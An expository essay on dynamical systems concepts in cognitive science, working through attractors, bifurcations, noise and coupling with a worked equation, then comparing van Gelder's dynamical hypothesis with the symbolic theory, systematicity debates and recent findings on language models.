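# Dynamical systems concepts in the study of cognition and real-time control

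## States, attractors, transients, bifurcations and coupling

Dynamical systems theory is the mathematics of change over time. Physicists use it to study pendulums and planets, and since the 1980s some psychologists and neuroscientists have used it to study perception, decision-making and action. They treat a reach or a choice as a continuous process and ask where it settles and what makes it shift to a different state. *Dynamics of cognition* (Riley and Holden, 2012) traces the early successes to research on rhythmic movement, which plainly changes from moment to moment and could already be recorded with good instruments. Work on infant development and speech perception followed.

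Some researchers hold that cognition is a dynamical process and not a computation. Others hold the older view that thinking is manipulating symbols according to rules. A third group holds that neural networks compute through their dynamics. The debate uses a fairly small number of mathematical concepts, and one equation is enough to introduce most of them.

### One equation, three fixed points

A dynamical system is a set of variables together with a rule for how they change. The values of the variables at one moment are the system's state. Following the definitions that Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, give, one can picture the state as a point in a state space, which contains every state the system can be in. As time passes the point moves, and its path is a trajectory. A pendulum needs two numbers, angle and speed, so its state space is a plane.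 The system used here needs only one number, x, so its state space is a line. The rule is:

dx/dt = x − x³ + h

The left side is the rate of change of x. When this rate is positive, x rises; when it is negative, x falls; when it is zero, x stays constant. The term h is an outside influence, set to zero for now. *Bifurcations*, a chapter of UC San Diego physics lecture notes, derives a slightly more general version of the equation from a crude model of a magnet, where x is the magnetisation and h is the applied field. In a psychological model, x might be a leaning towards one of two responses, and h a bias in favour of one of them.

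With h = 0, x stays constant where x − x³ = 0, so the fixed points are −1, 0 and 1. At x = 0.5 the rate is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, so x rises towards 1. At x = 1.5 the rate is 1.5 − 3.375 = −1.875, so x falls towards 1. The fixed point at 1 is therefore an attractor, which is a state, or set of states, to which the system returns from nearby starting points. The same arithmetic with the signs reversed shows that −1 is also an attractor. The fixed point at 0 is unstable because even the slightest displacement from it grows. Every positive starting point leads to 1 and every negative one to −1. These two sets of starting points, separated by 0, are the attractors' basins of attraction.

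A common picture is a ball in a landscape with two valleys separated by a ridge. The ball moves as if through syrup, because x has no momentum and never overshoots.

In this literature, an attractor's stability is the speed at which the state returns to it after a small push. Pushing the state from 1 to 1.1 gives a rate of change of 1.1 − 1.331 = −0.231, and pushing it only to 1.01 gives −0.0203. As the push gets smaller, the rate gets closer to −2 times the size of the push. The recovery rate at x = 1 is therefore −2, which is the slope of the right-hand side, 1 − 3x², at that point. A small push then shrinks by half every 0.35 time units. The part of the trajectory before the system reaches its attractor is the transient.

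### Turning up h

Suppose the system is in the left-hand attractor and h rises very slowly. A quantity like h, whose gradual change can alter which attractors exist, is called a control parameter. At first, the attractor moves slightly to the right, the unstable point moves left toward it, and the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances.

| h | Left-hand attractor | Recovery rate there | Time for a small push to halve | Variance under weak noise, relative to h = 0 |
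|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −2.00 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.20 | −0.88 | −1.32 | 0.53 | 1.5 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | −0.86 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 0.35 | −0.71 | −0.53 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | −0.19 | 3.7 | 10.5 |

The attractor and the unstable point merge when the recovery rate reaches zero, which happens when 1 − 3x² = 0. On the left this gives x ≈ −0.577, and substituting that into the equation gives h = 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. Above this value of h, neither point exists, and the state moves to the one remaining attractor, on the right, which is at about 1.15 when the other two points merge.

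A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's attractors as a control parameter crosses a critical value. In a saddle-node bifurcation, a stable and an unstable point collide and vanish. Bifurcations interest psychologists because a smooth change in a cause can produce an abrupt change in behaviour without a separate mechanism to trigger the switch. The best-known candidate is the change that occurs when people move two fingers in alternation, faster and faster, and at some speed slip into moving them together.

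Lowering h back to 0 leaves the state at 1 instead of returning it to −1, and the state stays on the right until h falls below −0.385. Between the two critical values, the system can be in either state, depending on its history. Switching at different parameter values according to the direction of change is called hysteresis. Experimenters can look for it by raising a control parameter, lowering it again, and comparing the two switching points.

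The third column of the table shows critical slowing down, in which recovery weakens as a bifurcation approaches. An experimenter can also test for this by nudging the system at several values of the control parameter and timing its return. But not every switch is preceded by slowing. Titus, Gelbaum and colleagues (2019) point out in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* that a basin of attraction can narrow while its walls steepen, so that recovery gets faster even though the system becomes easier to knock out of the basin.

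### Noise

Small disturbances affect every real system, so modellers usually add random noise to the equation. The state then wanders around its attractor, and it wanders farther when it recovers more slowly. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives the standard result for small fluctuations: the variance is the square of the noise strength divided by twice the size of the recovery rate. With the noise held constant, the variance at h = 0.38 is therefore about ten times the variance at h = 0. These larger fluctuations near a bifurcation are called critical fluctuations. They also last longer, so the correlation between two measurements half a time unit apart rises from 0.37 at h = 0 to 0.91 at h = 0.38.

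Rising variance alone is weak evidence of an approaching bifurcation. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, notes that strengthening noise produces the same upward trend even when no bifurcation is near. Masuda therefore tests for the characteristic shape of the rise, which steepens sharply near the critical value. In 100 simulated runs of a noisy two-valley system, the method gave a warning before the bifurcation every time, but its estimates of the bifurcation's location varied considerably between runs. The choice of measurement also matters. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) reports that in systems with momentum, the slowing can be clear in position but absent from the correlations of velocity.

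Noise can also carry the state over the ridge without a bifurcation. *Data-driven analysis of metastability in a stochastic bistable system* (Banerjee, Santos Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-variable system that contains the worked equation at h = 0 as a special case. The ridge in that system is 0.25 above the valley floors. For weak noise of strength α, the average wait for a switch is about 4.4 × e^(0.5/α²) time units. Because α is in the exponent, halving it from 0.4 to 0.2 lengthens the average wait from about 100 time units to about 1.2 million.

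The height of the ridge is also in the exponent, and raising h lowers the ridge on the left-hand side. At h = 0.3 the ridge is a tenth of its original height, so switches that were extremely rare become common well before h reaches 0.385. A noisy system therefore tends to jump early, at a somewhat different value of h each time, which makes hysteresis harder to detect. If the control parameter changes slowly enough for chance crossings in both directions, the two switching points move closer together, so failing to find hysteresis does not by itself rule out two attractors.

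### What an attractor leaves behind

When h is slightly above the critical value, at 0.385 + ε, no fixed point remains on the left to stop a state that starts there. But near x = −0.577 the rate of change is still very small, roughly ε + 1.73y², where y is the distance from that point. The state therefore moves slowly past this point and then quickly to the right.

Kuehn (2008), in *Scaling of Saddle-Node Bifurcations*, calculates that in the simplest case the time such a passage takes scales as one over the square root of the distance past the bifurcation. For the worked equation, the passage takes about π/√(1.73ε) time units, or about 24 at ε = 0.01 and 12 at ε = 0.04, so quadrupling the distance halves the delay. By contrast, the stretch from x = 0 to x = 1.1 takes only about two time units.

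Koch and Nandan (2026), in *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems*, call the slow region a ghost of the vanished attractor. They argue that transients deserve much more attention, partly because a living system's surroundings often push it toward a new state before it can settle. Long transients can arise from ghosts, from processes that run at very different speeds, and from passing close to an unstable point.

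In 20 time units of data, a lingering transient looks much like a stable state, and when it ends, the switch seems to have no cause. Many short recordings from different starting points can be more informative than a single recording. *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis* (2026) trained neural networks on simulated trajectories of this equation, each only 0.25 time units long, using 51 starting points and 51 values of the control parameter. The trained model recovered the fixed points and the range of h in which two attractors coexist. Psychologists can rarely sample a person's starting states that thoroughly.

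### Coupling

So far h has been a knob that somebody turns. Suppose instead that h changes by a rule of its own, and that the rule depends on x:

dh/dt = −0.01x

Suppose x starts near 1. Because x is positive, h falls slowly, and x follows the right-hand attractor down until h reaches −0.385, where that attractor disappears and x jumps to the left-hand one. Now x is negative, so h rises until it reaches 0.385, where the left-hand attractor disappears and x jumps back. The cycle takes about 190 time units and repeats indefinitely. It requires both variables to change, since x settles down if h is fixed, and h drifts steadily in one direction if x is fixed.

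Coupling is a relation in which the state of one system continuously affects how another changes. Here the coupling runs in both directions, and x and h produce the rhythm together, so asking which one drives the other gets no useful answer. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, applied the idea to animals and robots, treating an agent and its environment as two coupled systems that are jointly responsible for the agent's behaviour. Schöner gives an everyday example in *Dynamical Systems Approaches to Cognition*. To handle an object, a person first looks at it, the look changes what reaches the eye, and the new image affects the next movement.

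Similar systems can also be coupled to one another. For example, two copies of the worked equation, with states x and y, are coupled if each supplies the other's h, with c·y for the first and c·x for the second. When c is small, the pair has four attractors, since each member can settle on either side. Once c exceeds 0.5, the states with the members on opposite sides become unstable, and the only remaining attractors have both on the same side. One number, such as the sum of x and y, is then enough to tell which attractor the pair has settled into. A collective variable is a single quantity that describes the joint pattern of many parts. For two moving fingers, the usual choice is relative phase, which is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. *Mean-field theory for double-well systems on degree-heterogeneous networks* (2022) covers larger networks of two-valley systems, where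 a switch in one member can set off switches in its neighbours.

A system produces autonomous dynamics by itself, whereas incoming signals cause input-driven dynamics. When variables are coupled, the distinction depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If an experimenter changes h, the resulting jump in x is input-driven. If h follows the rule above, x and h together form an autonomous system, although x alone is still input-driven. No circuit in a brain is fully isolated, so Khona and Fiete call a circuit effectively autonomous during periods when its inputs are steady and favour none of its candidate attractor states.

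### Points, lines, rings and cycles

The two attractors of the original equation are point attractors, meaning that the state goes to one point and stops. The coupled pair of x and h has a cyclic attractor, or limit cycle, which is a closed loop that the state keeps travelling around. The pair is a rescaled form of the van der Pol oscillator, which Riley and Holden use to show that trajectories starting inside or outside the loop end up on it.

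A line attractor is a continuous row of stable states. In the simplest model, a quantity r decays but also feeds back on itself, dr/dt = −r + w·r + input. If w is exactly 1, decay and feedback cancel, and r stays constant without input. An input of 0.2 lasting one time unit raises r by 0.2, and r stays at the new value, so it keeps a running total of its input. A network can use this mechanism to hold a graded value, such as eye position or the evidence accumulated so far. However, w must be tuned precisely. With w at 0.99 and no input, r loses half its value in about 69 time units. A ring attractor is a row of stable states that closes on itself, which suits quantities like compass heading, where 359 degrees is close to 1 degree.

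A small push to the state can distinguish these attractors, at least in principle. If the attractor is a point, the state returns to it. If it is a line or a ring, the state returns to the line or ring but keeps any displacement along it. If it is a cycle, the state returns to the cycle, usually ahead of or behind where it would have been without the push.

### Symbols, connections and representations

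In a symbolic model, rules operate on discrete, structured representations. "Anna sees Ben" and "Ben sees Anna" contain the same symbols in different positions, and a rule for forming the passive applies to the positions, whatever names fill them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the classical theory of mind built on this idea as the view that the mind resembles a digital computer processing a symbolic language.

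A connectionist model, or neural network, consists of many simple units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Each unit adds up its inputs and passes on a signal. The modeller usually sets the weights by training on examples instead of writing rules, and such networks have learned to recognise faces and to read. Schöner observes that a network whose units feed back on one another is a dynamical system, because its present activity depends on its earlier activity.

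A representation is an internal state that stands for something and that the system uses as a stand-in for it. A tree's rings track its age but don't represent it in this sense, because nothing in the tree uses them to tell how old it is. Many authors use looser definitions. Khona and Fiete require only that a system assigns inputs to internal states and can reliably retrieve those states when cued. Schöner counts a localised peak of neural activation as a unit of representation. Beer leaves open the question of when an internal state of a coupled brain, body and environment represents anything.

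## The case that cognition is a dynamical system and not a computation

Many psychologists took cognition to be computation partly because they could not picture an alternative. In a 1995 article, the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed one. According to *What else could it be?* (2010), a psychology blog's summary of the article, he wanted to show that a different account was possible, not to rule out computation. His example was the centrifugal governor, an eighteenth-century device that keeps a steam engine running at a constant speed.

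### The governor

In cotton mills, a steam engine turned a flywheel, which drove the spinning machines. Spinning needs a steady speed, but the engine sped up when boiler pressure rose and slowed down when its load increased. Someone or something had to keep adjusting the throttle valve, which controls how much steam reaches the pistons.

James Watt solved the problem with a mechanism that, according to Bechtel (1998) in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, millers already used in windmills. A vertical spindle turned with the flywheel. Two arms hung from hinges on the spindle, each with a metal ball at its end. When the engine ran faster, the balls swung outward and up, and a linkage from the arms partly closed the valve. Less steam reached the engine, so it slowed down. When the engine ran too slowly, the arms dropped and the valve opened.

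The equation for the arms is:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, and the left side is the acceleration of that angle. The engine's speed is ω and the gearing is n, so the spindle turns at speed nω. The first term on the right is the outward effect of the balls' spinning. The second is the effect of gravity, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is the length of the arms. The third is friction at the hinges.

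If the arms are half a metre long and the spindle turns 60 times a minute, the outward fling balances gravity with the arms about 60 degrees from vertical, and they settle there. They settle at about 52 degrees at 54 turns a minute and about 66 degrees at 66 turns. Below about 42 turns, they hang straight down. Above that speed, hanging straight down is no longer stable and a raised angle becomes the attractor, so the governor has a bifurcation with engine speed as its control parameter.

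This equation treats the engine's speed as fixed, but the arms change that speed by moving the valve. A full description needs a second equation, in which the rate of change of ω depends on the valve setting and the load. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, describes engine speed as a state variable of the engine and an outside influence on the governor, and the arm angle as a state variable of the governor and, through the valve, an outside influence on the engine. The two are coupled in the same way as x and h in the earlier example.

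Coupling a governor to an engine doesn't guarantee a steady speed. *Bifurcation Analysis of the Watt Governor System* treats the two as one system and studies its Hopf bifurcation, at which a steady state loses its stability and a small, regular oscillation can appear. If the governor's arms move the valve too strongly, the engine keeps speeding up and slowing down. If the engine's speed were held fixed, friction would bring the arms to rest, so the oscillation depends on the engine and governor acting on each other.

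### A governor that computes

Van Gelder then asked how a computer might do the same job. In Wheeler's account of the argument, which draws on a 1992 report by van Gelder, the program runs like this:

1. Measure the flywheel's speed.
2. Compare that figure with the speed wanted.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, calculate the valve movement that would change it, and move the valve.
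4. Go back to the start.

Such a machine needs a speed gauge, a pressure gauge, devices for the calculations, a motor for the valve and an executive that runs the steps in order. Watt's governor has no pressure gauge, because a rise in pressure affects the arms only by changing the engine's speed. It also does not store a target speed and subtract the actual speed from it. The lengths of its parts and the setting of the linkage determine the speed at which the engine settles.

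Wheeler lists five differences that van Gelder saw between the two governors. The program works on representations; it divides into specialised parts that pass messages; it measures, computes and acts in separate stages; its timing has no fixed relation to the engine's; and an algorithm describes it better than a differential equation. Wheeler notes that the division into parts and the separate stages follow from the use of representations, given how van Gelder uses the terms, and that the choice of mathematics depends on the case having already been made. The argument therefore rests on representation and timing. Van Gelder denied that the arm angle represents the engine's speed, but Bechtel and others disagree.

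The program specifies the order of its steps but not how long they take. *What else could it be?* notes that the calculation could even take ten years, provided that this was quick enough to keep the flywheel steady. The arms of Watt's governor, by contrast, move while the engine moves, and the equation gives their position at every instant.

The coupled governor also lags, so the blog summary overstates the difference when it goes further and says the governor has no lag to correct for. In the example above, if the spindle jumps from 60 to 66 turns a minute, the arms are still at 60 degrees at that moment. Even without friction, they need about a quarter of a second to reach 66 degrees, and delays like this help to make the oscillation possible. A fast computer could respond sooner. The remaining difference is that the length of the delay follows from the governor's equation, whereas an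 engineer has to add it to the program's list of steps as a fact about the hardware.

The governor therefore shows that a task can seem to require calculation and still be solved without any. To apply this to cognition, van Gelder needs the further premise, stated by Wheeler, that governing an engine and behaving like a person both consist of subtle interaction with surroundings that keep changing. This is plausible for walking over rough ground, but less so for planning a journey to a city one has never seen, because the city does not affect the planner from moment to moment.

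### The hypothesis of 1998

By 1998 van Gelder had turned the example into a general two-part hypothesis with the slogan that cognitive agents are dynamical systems. It covers people and other animals, and it leaves open whether a digital computer could think.

The nature hypothesis holds that, for every kind of cognitive performance a natural agent exhibits, the agent instantiates some quantitative system at the highest relevant level of causal organisation, and that performances of that kind are the behaviour of that system. An agent instantiates a system by having the properties that make up its variables. A person therefore instantiates many dynamical systems, perhaps one for choosing between gambles and another for coordinating two fingers, and is not identical with any one of them. The variables can be larger-scale quantities than the firing rates of neurons, such as the strength of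 a preference, and some can lie outside the body.

The phrase "highest relevant level" keeps the claim from being trivial. A laptop's voltages change continuously, but van Gelder holds that the system that explains how it calculates a tax bill is digital. If a digital system also explained a person's mental processes, the nature hypothesis would be false, even if the activity of their neurons was continuous.

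The knowledge hypothesis is that researchers can and should understand this causal organisation by building dynamical models, using dynamical systems theory and adopting a broadly dynamical perspective. Adopting that perspective partly means emphasising when a system passes through its states as well as which states it passes through, and describing a state by its position relative to other states instead of by the symbols that compose it. The hypothesis about nature could be true and the knowledge hypothesis false, because thinking might be a quantitative system with too many interacting variables for anyone to model usefully. Van Gelder regards success in modelling as the best evidence for the hypothesis about nature.

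Van Gelder calls a system dynamical to the extent that it is quantitative in any of three senses. A system is quantitative in state when there are distances between its states and its behaviour depends systematically on those distances. The equation dx/dt = x − x³ + h qualifies, since a state twice as far from the attractor returns about twice as fast, as long as both distances are small. A system is quantitative in time when the amount of change depends systematically on the amount of time that has passed, so that one can speak of rates. The same equation meets this condition too. In the third sense, a system's rates of change also depend on its current rates of change. The governor is an example, because friction makes the acceleration of its arms depend on their velocity.

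He contrasts this with a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of instructions. The machine's next step depends on which symbol it reads, not on any distance between symbols. Its steps have an order but no duration, and van Gelder remarks that the names in a telephone directory could label them as well as the integers do.

Van Gelder changed his mind, or at least his strategy, with this definition. In the 1992 version that Wheeler describes, he counted Turing machines as dynamical systems of a peculiar kind and placed cognitive systems near the Watt governor in the space of possible systems. That nearness is hard to measure, whereas the later definition gives researchers a criterion to apply. However, the later definition uses "dynamical system" more narrowly than most mathematicians do.

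### What the arguments would prove

Van Gelder offered several arguments for the hypothesis and said that none was decisive. One draws on the success of dynamics elsewhere in science. Many natural processes, from the motion of planets to chemical reactions, have turned out to be sets of quantities that change together, so it would be unsurprising if cognition did too. He conceded that this is weak evidence alone, because cognition differs from other phenomena in important ways, and he added the successes of dynamical models in psychology itself, such as those of finger coordination and decision-making. Even if fully accepted, the argument shows little more than that the approach is promising, since Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, had argued for the computational hypothesis in the same way, from the successes of computational models. The successes of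 the two approaches therefore have to be compared topic by topic.

He gives more weight to time. Every cognitive process takes place in continuous time, and whether it succeeds often depends on its timing, as in catching a ball or taking turns in conversation. Computational models replace continuous time with a sequence of steps. Port (2000), in *Dynamical Systems Hypothesis in Cognitive Science*, adds that a dynamical model can directly include reaction times and the rhythms of movement, speech and music, and can relate them to one another.

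If this is right, a complete theory of cognition must predict durations. But a theorist who thinks cognition works by manipulating symbols can accept that and add assumptions about how long each operation takes. Wheeler considers real-time control software, in which programmers do account for timing, and replies that the extra complexity shows how badly time fits into digital computation. But this awkwardness does not show that such a system is impossible.

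*Place of Time in Cognition*, a defence of the symbolic theory, argues that the real disagreement is about the goals of psychology and the multiple realisability of cognitive states. A state is multiply realisable if physically different systems can share it. A creature might, for example, go through the same chain of reasoning as a person, but a thousand times more slowly. Facts about timing do not settle whether this difference matters to psychology. Someone who holds that the creature and the person share a psychology will treat speed as a detail of the hardware, while someone who thinks psychology should explain how people cope with a moving world will say that the slow creature lacks most of what needs explaining.

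Another argument starts from the fact that cognition is embedded in a nervous system, which is in a body, which is in an environment. Physicists already describe bodies and their surroundings with differential equations, which is one reason why, as Schöner notes, the dynamical and embodied approaches to cognition are so closely linked. If cognition is dynamical too, a theorist can write one set of equations for the whole system. In Port's example, a dancer's hearing is coupled to the music, and the dancer's limbs are coupled to both. A symbolic theory must also explain how continuous signals become symbols and how symbols become movements.

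If all this is right, a dynamical theory would be easier to connect with biology and physics. That doesn't make the theory true, because systems of different kinds can work together, as when a digital controller runs a steam engine. The embeddedness argument is strongest where brain, body and surroundings affect one another too quickly and continuously for anyone to separate input from processing. How much of cognition is like that is an empirical question.

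Van Gelder also argues that, because nobody designs a brain or maintains its organisation from outside, a theory of cognition has to fit with an account of how order arises and persists by itself. Dynamical systems theory is the main mathematical tool for describing such self-organisation. This supports a dynamical account of how cognitive abilities develop, although a self-organising process might still produce a system that manipulates symbols.

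### Differences among the holders

The people who hold this position do quite different kinds of research. Scott Kelso looks for laws of coordination by measuring a collective variable, usually relative phase, and studying how its stability changes as people move faster. Such a law can hold even if no one knows which neurons are responsible. Esther Thelen and Linda Smith study how infants acquire new abilities over weeks and months. Port explains that dynamics is attractive here because similar processes, running on different time scales, can account for both a single reach and the learning that accumulates over many reaches.

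Michael Turvey and Anthony Chemero combine dynamics with ecological psychology. This tradition, founded by James Gibson, studies the information an environment offers an animal as it moves. When someone walks towards a door, the whole visual scene expands in a pattern that depends on the walker's direction and speed. The walker uses this pattern to guide the next step, which then changes the pattern. For ecological psychologists, the dynamical system includes both the walker and the scene. Chemero argues that researchers need this theory to make sense of what produces the dynamics their equations describe.

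Randall Beer studies the coupling of agent, body and world by evolving simple simulated agents whose every variable he can inspect. Wheeler, whose view is close to Beer's, thinks the strongest case for dynamics comes from whole agents acting in a world. He warns that a dynamical model of one isolated ability can be as detached from perception and action as any symbolic model. That criticism would apply to some of the models van Gelder cites as successes.

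Proponents of the dynamical view also disagree about how much of cognition it covers. Van Gelder says that if mental arithmetic is literally digital symbol manipulation, they should accept it as an exception to the hypothesis. But he doubts that introspection shows this, because people can imagine numerals without having numerals in their heads, just as they can imagine the Eiffel Tower without having a tower there. Beer, as Wheeler reports his view in 1992, thought that a computational theory of deliberate reasoning might well be correct, since the idea of computation came from watching people reason deliberately. Port allows for discrete symbols in arithmetic and in producing sentences, but demands an account of the continuous processes that give rise to them. He points to computer hardware, where engineers give each memory cell two strong attractors so that its voltage settles into one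 or the other before the next tick of the clock.

Van Gelder allowed in 1998 that attractors or trajectories might serve as representations, and noted that some dynamicists did without them. The most radical proponents of the dynamical view go further. Favela (2020) argues in *The dynamical renaissance in neuroscience* that recent work on motor control encourages the stronger claim that neural systems are dynamical systems and that neuroscientists can explain them without appealing to representations.

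### Restatements since 2023

In *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, Beer (2023) rejects a single dynamical hypothesis. He considers the approaches in the field too rich and varied for one hypothesis to cover. He also considers the bare mathematical idea of a dynamical system "too weak to serve as a scientific theory of anything". The equation with two valleys, for instance, fits a magnet and a person's choice equally well, and it predicts nothing about either until someone specifies how to measure x and h.

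Van Gelder had made a similar concession in 1998, when he compared dynamics to computer science, a set of tools that researchers must adapt before they have a theory of any particular ability. But he kept one hypothesis broad enough for everybody, while Beer proposes a more specific framework that combines dynamics with ideas from ecological psychology, neuroscience, artificial life and research on embodied and situated agents. *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use* (Gregoromichelaki and Mills, 2025) describes one of the framework's commitments, a continuity principle, under which modellers should start with the simplest forms of cognition and work up to sophisticated ones. Beer's programme gives up some generality, so a failed model of a simple agent would count against it, but would hardly count against the claim that some quantitative system underlies every performance.

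Gregoromichelaki and Mills want a bolder position than Beer's. They read Beer as doubting that cognitive systems *are* dynamical systems, and they worry that this could reduce dynamics to a useful way of describing them. They propose a process metaphysics, in which change is basic and stability needs explaining. They acknowledge that a modeller can use dynamics without accepting this metaphysics, so the success of dynamical models would not establish it.

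Other recent work extends the 1998 hypothesis but does not settle what it means. Paxton, in *The Dynamical Hypothesis in Situ*, applies it to how people coordinate with each other. *From Cognitive Agents to Cognitive Systems* (2024) connects the hypothesis's development partly to questions from genetics, biology and neuroscience about how systems interact across scales of space and time.

Language remains the hardest case for the dynamical view, as some of its proponents acknowledge. The psychologist Joanna Rączaszek-Leonardi, whose work Gregoromichelaki and Mills discuss, treats words as constraints on what people do together. A shout of "stop" restricts what a listener does next, much as a wall restricts where a walker can go. But people can also separate words from the situation and rearrange them by rule, as in grammar or logic. She thinks neither the computational nor the dynamical approach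 has adequately explained how that ability grows out of continuous involvement with other people and things.

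## The case for symbols and rules

The symbolic theory begins with the ability to separate words from a situation and rearrange them by rule, which Rączaszek-Leonardi finds unexplained. Its best-known statement comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. The award citation printed with their lecture, Newell and Simon (1976), credits them with detailed theories of human problem solving and verbal learning, which they wrote as computer programs to simulate what people do. They drew a general hypothesis from this work about what intelligence requires.

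### Physical symbol systems

According to the passages in *Lecture 2 Quotes*, a physical symbol system contains symbol structures, also called expressions, and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. The symbols in an expression are physically related, for example by lying side by side. An expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in a way that depends on the object. For example, a file name designates a file because a computer that holds the name can open or delete the file.

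Newell and Simon's hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Serendip Studio's *Physical Symbol System Hypothesis* quotes their explanation that "necessary" means any intelligent system will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" means any physical symbol system of sufficient size can be organised further to become intelligent. A spreadsheet's lack of intelligence therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis, but an intelligent animal that used no symbol structures would. Nick Braisby and colleagues, commenting on van Gelder's 1998 article, thought this explicitness an advantage over van Gelder's hypothesis, which leaves the "highest relevant level" to intuition. But Newell and Simon's hypothesis is also imprecise, since a great deal depends on what an analyst will accept as a symbol.

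The theory's main attraction is that it explains how a physical process can handle symbols in ways that fit their meanings. From "if it rains, the match stops" and "it rains", a person concludes that the match stops. A machine can reach the same conclusion with a rule that checks only form: given IF P THEN Q and a separate P, write Q. The machine needs no information about weather, yet its conclusion is true whenever the premises are. Weiskopf's *The Place of Time in Cognition* describes thinking, on this theory, as a series of causal transitions that respond only to the form of symbols. These transitions still fit the symbols' meanings because the meaning of a complex symbol, such as SAD CLOWN, follows from the meanings of its parts and how they are combined.

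### John loves Mary

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used this picture to argue against connectionist models. They observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and they called this property systematicity. A tourist with a phrasebook lacks it, because memorising the sentence for "the waiter called the driver" doesn't teach the tourist to say that the driver called the waiter. Native speakers don't have such gaps, and Fodor and Pylyshyn held that thought doesn't either.

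Structured symbols explain why a person who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Both thoughts use the same symbols for John, Mary and loving, and the same way of combining them to mark who does the loving. A simple network, by contrast, might have a separate unit for each thought, so it could have one without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a modeller could wire a network to have both, but they objected that systematicity would then be an accident of the wiring, when it seems to be a law of human thought. If a network did contain parts that combined like symbols, they would regard it as the hardware on which a symbolic mind runs.

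How systematic people are is open to question. A rule that puts one clause inside another can be applied any number of times, but most people lose track of "the rat the cat the dog chased bit died". Symbolic theorists attribute this to limited memory and keep the rule. Jeffrey Elman, who trained networks to predict the next word in a sentence, argued that his networks' limitations and errors resembled people's, which would mean that the failures come from the mechanism that processes sentences.

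The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa has also pointed out that symbols don't guarantee systematicity. A programmer could write a grammar that allows "John loves Mary" and forbids "Mary loves John". To explain why minds aren't like that, the symbolic theorist has to add that minds contain general rules, not arbitrary lists of permitted sentences. So both sides need a further assumption, though the symbolic theorist's is more natural, because one general rule is simpler than a list.

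### Structure in networks and fields

Paul Smolensky's reply was to give networks roles. Suppose that the activity of two units represents a person, with John as (1, 0) and Mary as (0, 1). Adding the two patterns gives (1, 1) whoever loves whom, so the order is lost. Now suppose that there are two roles as well, lover (1, 0) and beloved (0, 1), and that the network multiplies each person's pattern by the pattern for that person's role. The result is a grid of four numbers, with a row for each person and a column for each role:

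| | Lover | Beloved |
|---|---|---|
| "John loves Mary": John | 1 | 0 |
| "John loves Mary": Mary | 0 | 1 |
| "Mary loves John": John | 0 | 1 |
| "Mary loves John": Mary | 1 | 0 |

The two thoughts are now different patterns built from the same materials, and a further multiplication recovers who fills which role. The method still works with larger and overlapping patterns, but then no single unit stands for John. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that the symbol for John is then not present in the pattern and so cannot cause anything. David Chalmers had already shown in 1990 that a network can process patterns that lack such symbols. He trained one network to compress sentences into patterns of activity and another to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for its passive, without first extracting the words.

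Dynamic field theory handles roles differently. It models decisions as stable peaks of activation over a continuous dimension such as position. In a model of spatial language that John Lipinski, Gregor Schöner and colleagues published in 2012, one field holds the location of the reference object and another holds the location of the target. To find "the red object to the left of the green one", the model forms a peak at the green object in the reference field, expresses the other locations relative to that peak, and lets the locations that best fit "left" and "red" compete until one wins. If the colours in the phrase are exchanged, the contents of the two fields are exchanged too, but the model uses the same connections. The model is therefore systematic about the relations its designers built in. For a sentence with several nested relations, it needs either more fields or a way to use the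 same ones in turn.

A symbolic theorist can reply that a field reserved for the reference object is a slot, that a peak in it is a symbol, and that the model merely implements the symbolic theory. Van Gelder denied that dynamical systems with combinatorial structure must be mere implementations. In his commentary, the computer scientist Alan Bundy suggested a way to help decide the question. Engineers try to build software that hides the workings of the hardware, but early attempts to store logical statements in neural networks "leaked". When asked for an object with certain properties, a network could return one that nobody had stored, a kind of average of several stored objects. If people make errors like this, a purely symbolic description will fail to predict them, and the explanation should include the underlying dynamics. If they don't, the symbolic description is enough for psychology.

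Language models have since become the largest test of whether networks can be systematic. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni taught people invented words, some naming colours and others acting as instructions, such as "repeat three times". People combined the words correctly about four times in five. A standard network trained on many small invented languages, each with different word meanings, did about as well, but it failed tests that required longer outputs than those in its training.

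Language models in use in 2025 and 2026 are far larger and have no built-in grammar, yet they keep track of who did what to whom in new sentences and write long programs in which one misplaced symbol would cause an error. Networks can therefore be systematic without anyone building in the rules, though this doesn't show what they learn. In 2025 Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues examined how a language model with 70 billion connection strengths continued patterns such as "first item, second item, first item" with unfamiliar words. Components in its early layers converted the words into something like variables, components in the middle layers continued the pattern over those variables, and later ones looked up which word each variable stood for. This mechanism, which no one designed, is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn said a systematic mind would need.

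Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for an explanation of systematicity is harder to meet. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text written by people who are already systematic. Their success therefore shows that a network can become systematic, but it is much weaker evidence about why every human child does so from far less language.

### Is every computer a dynamical system?

Several commentators on van Gelder's 1998 article rejected the choice between computation and dynamics. A digital computer has states and a rule that takes it from each state to the next, which is all that many mathematicians require of a dynamical system. On that definition, saying that people are dynamical systems does not rule out that they are also computers.

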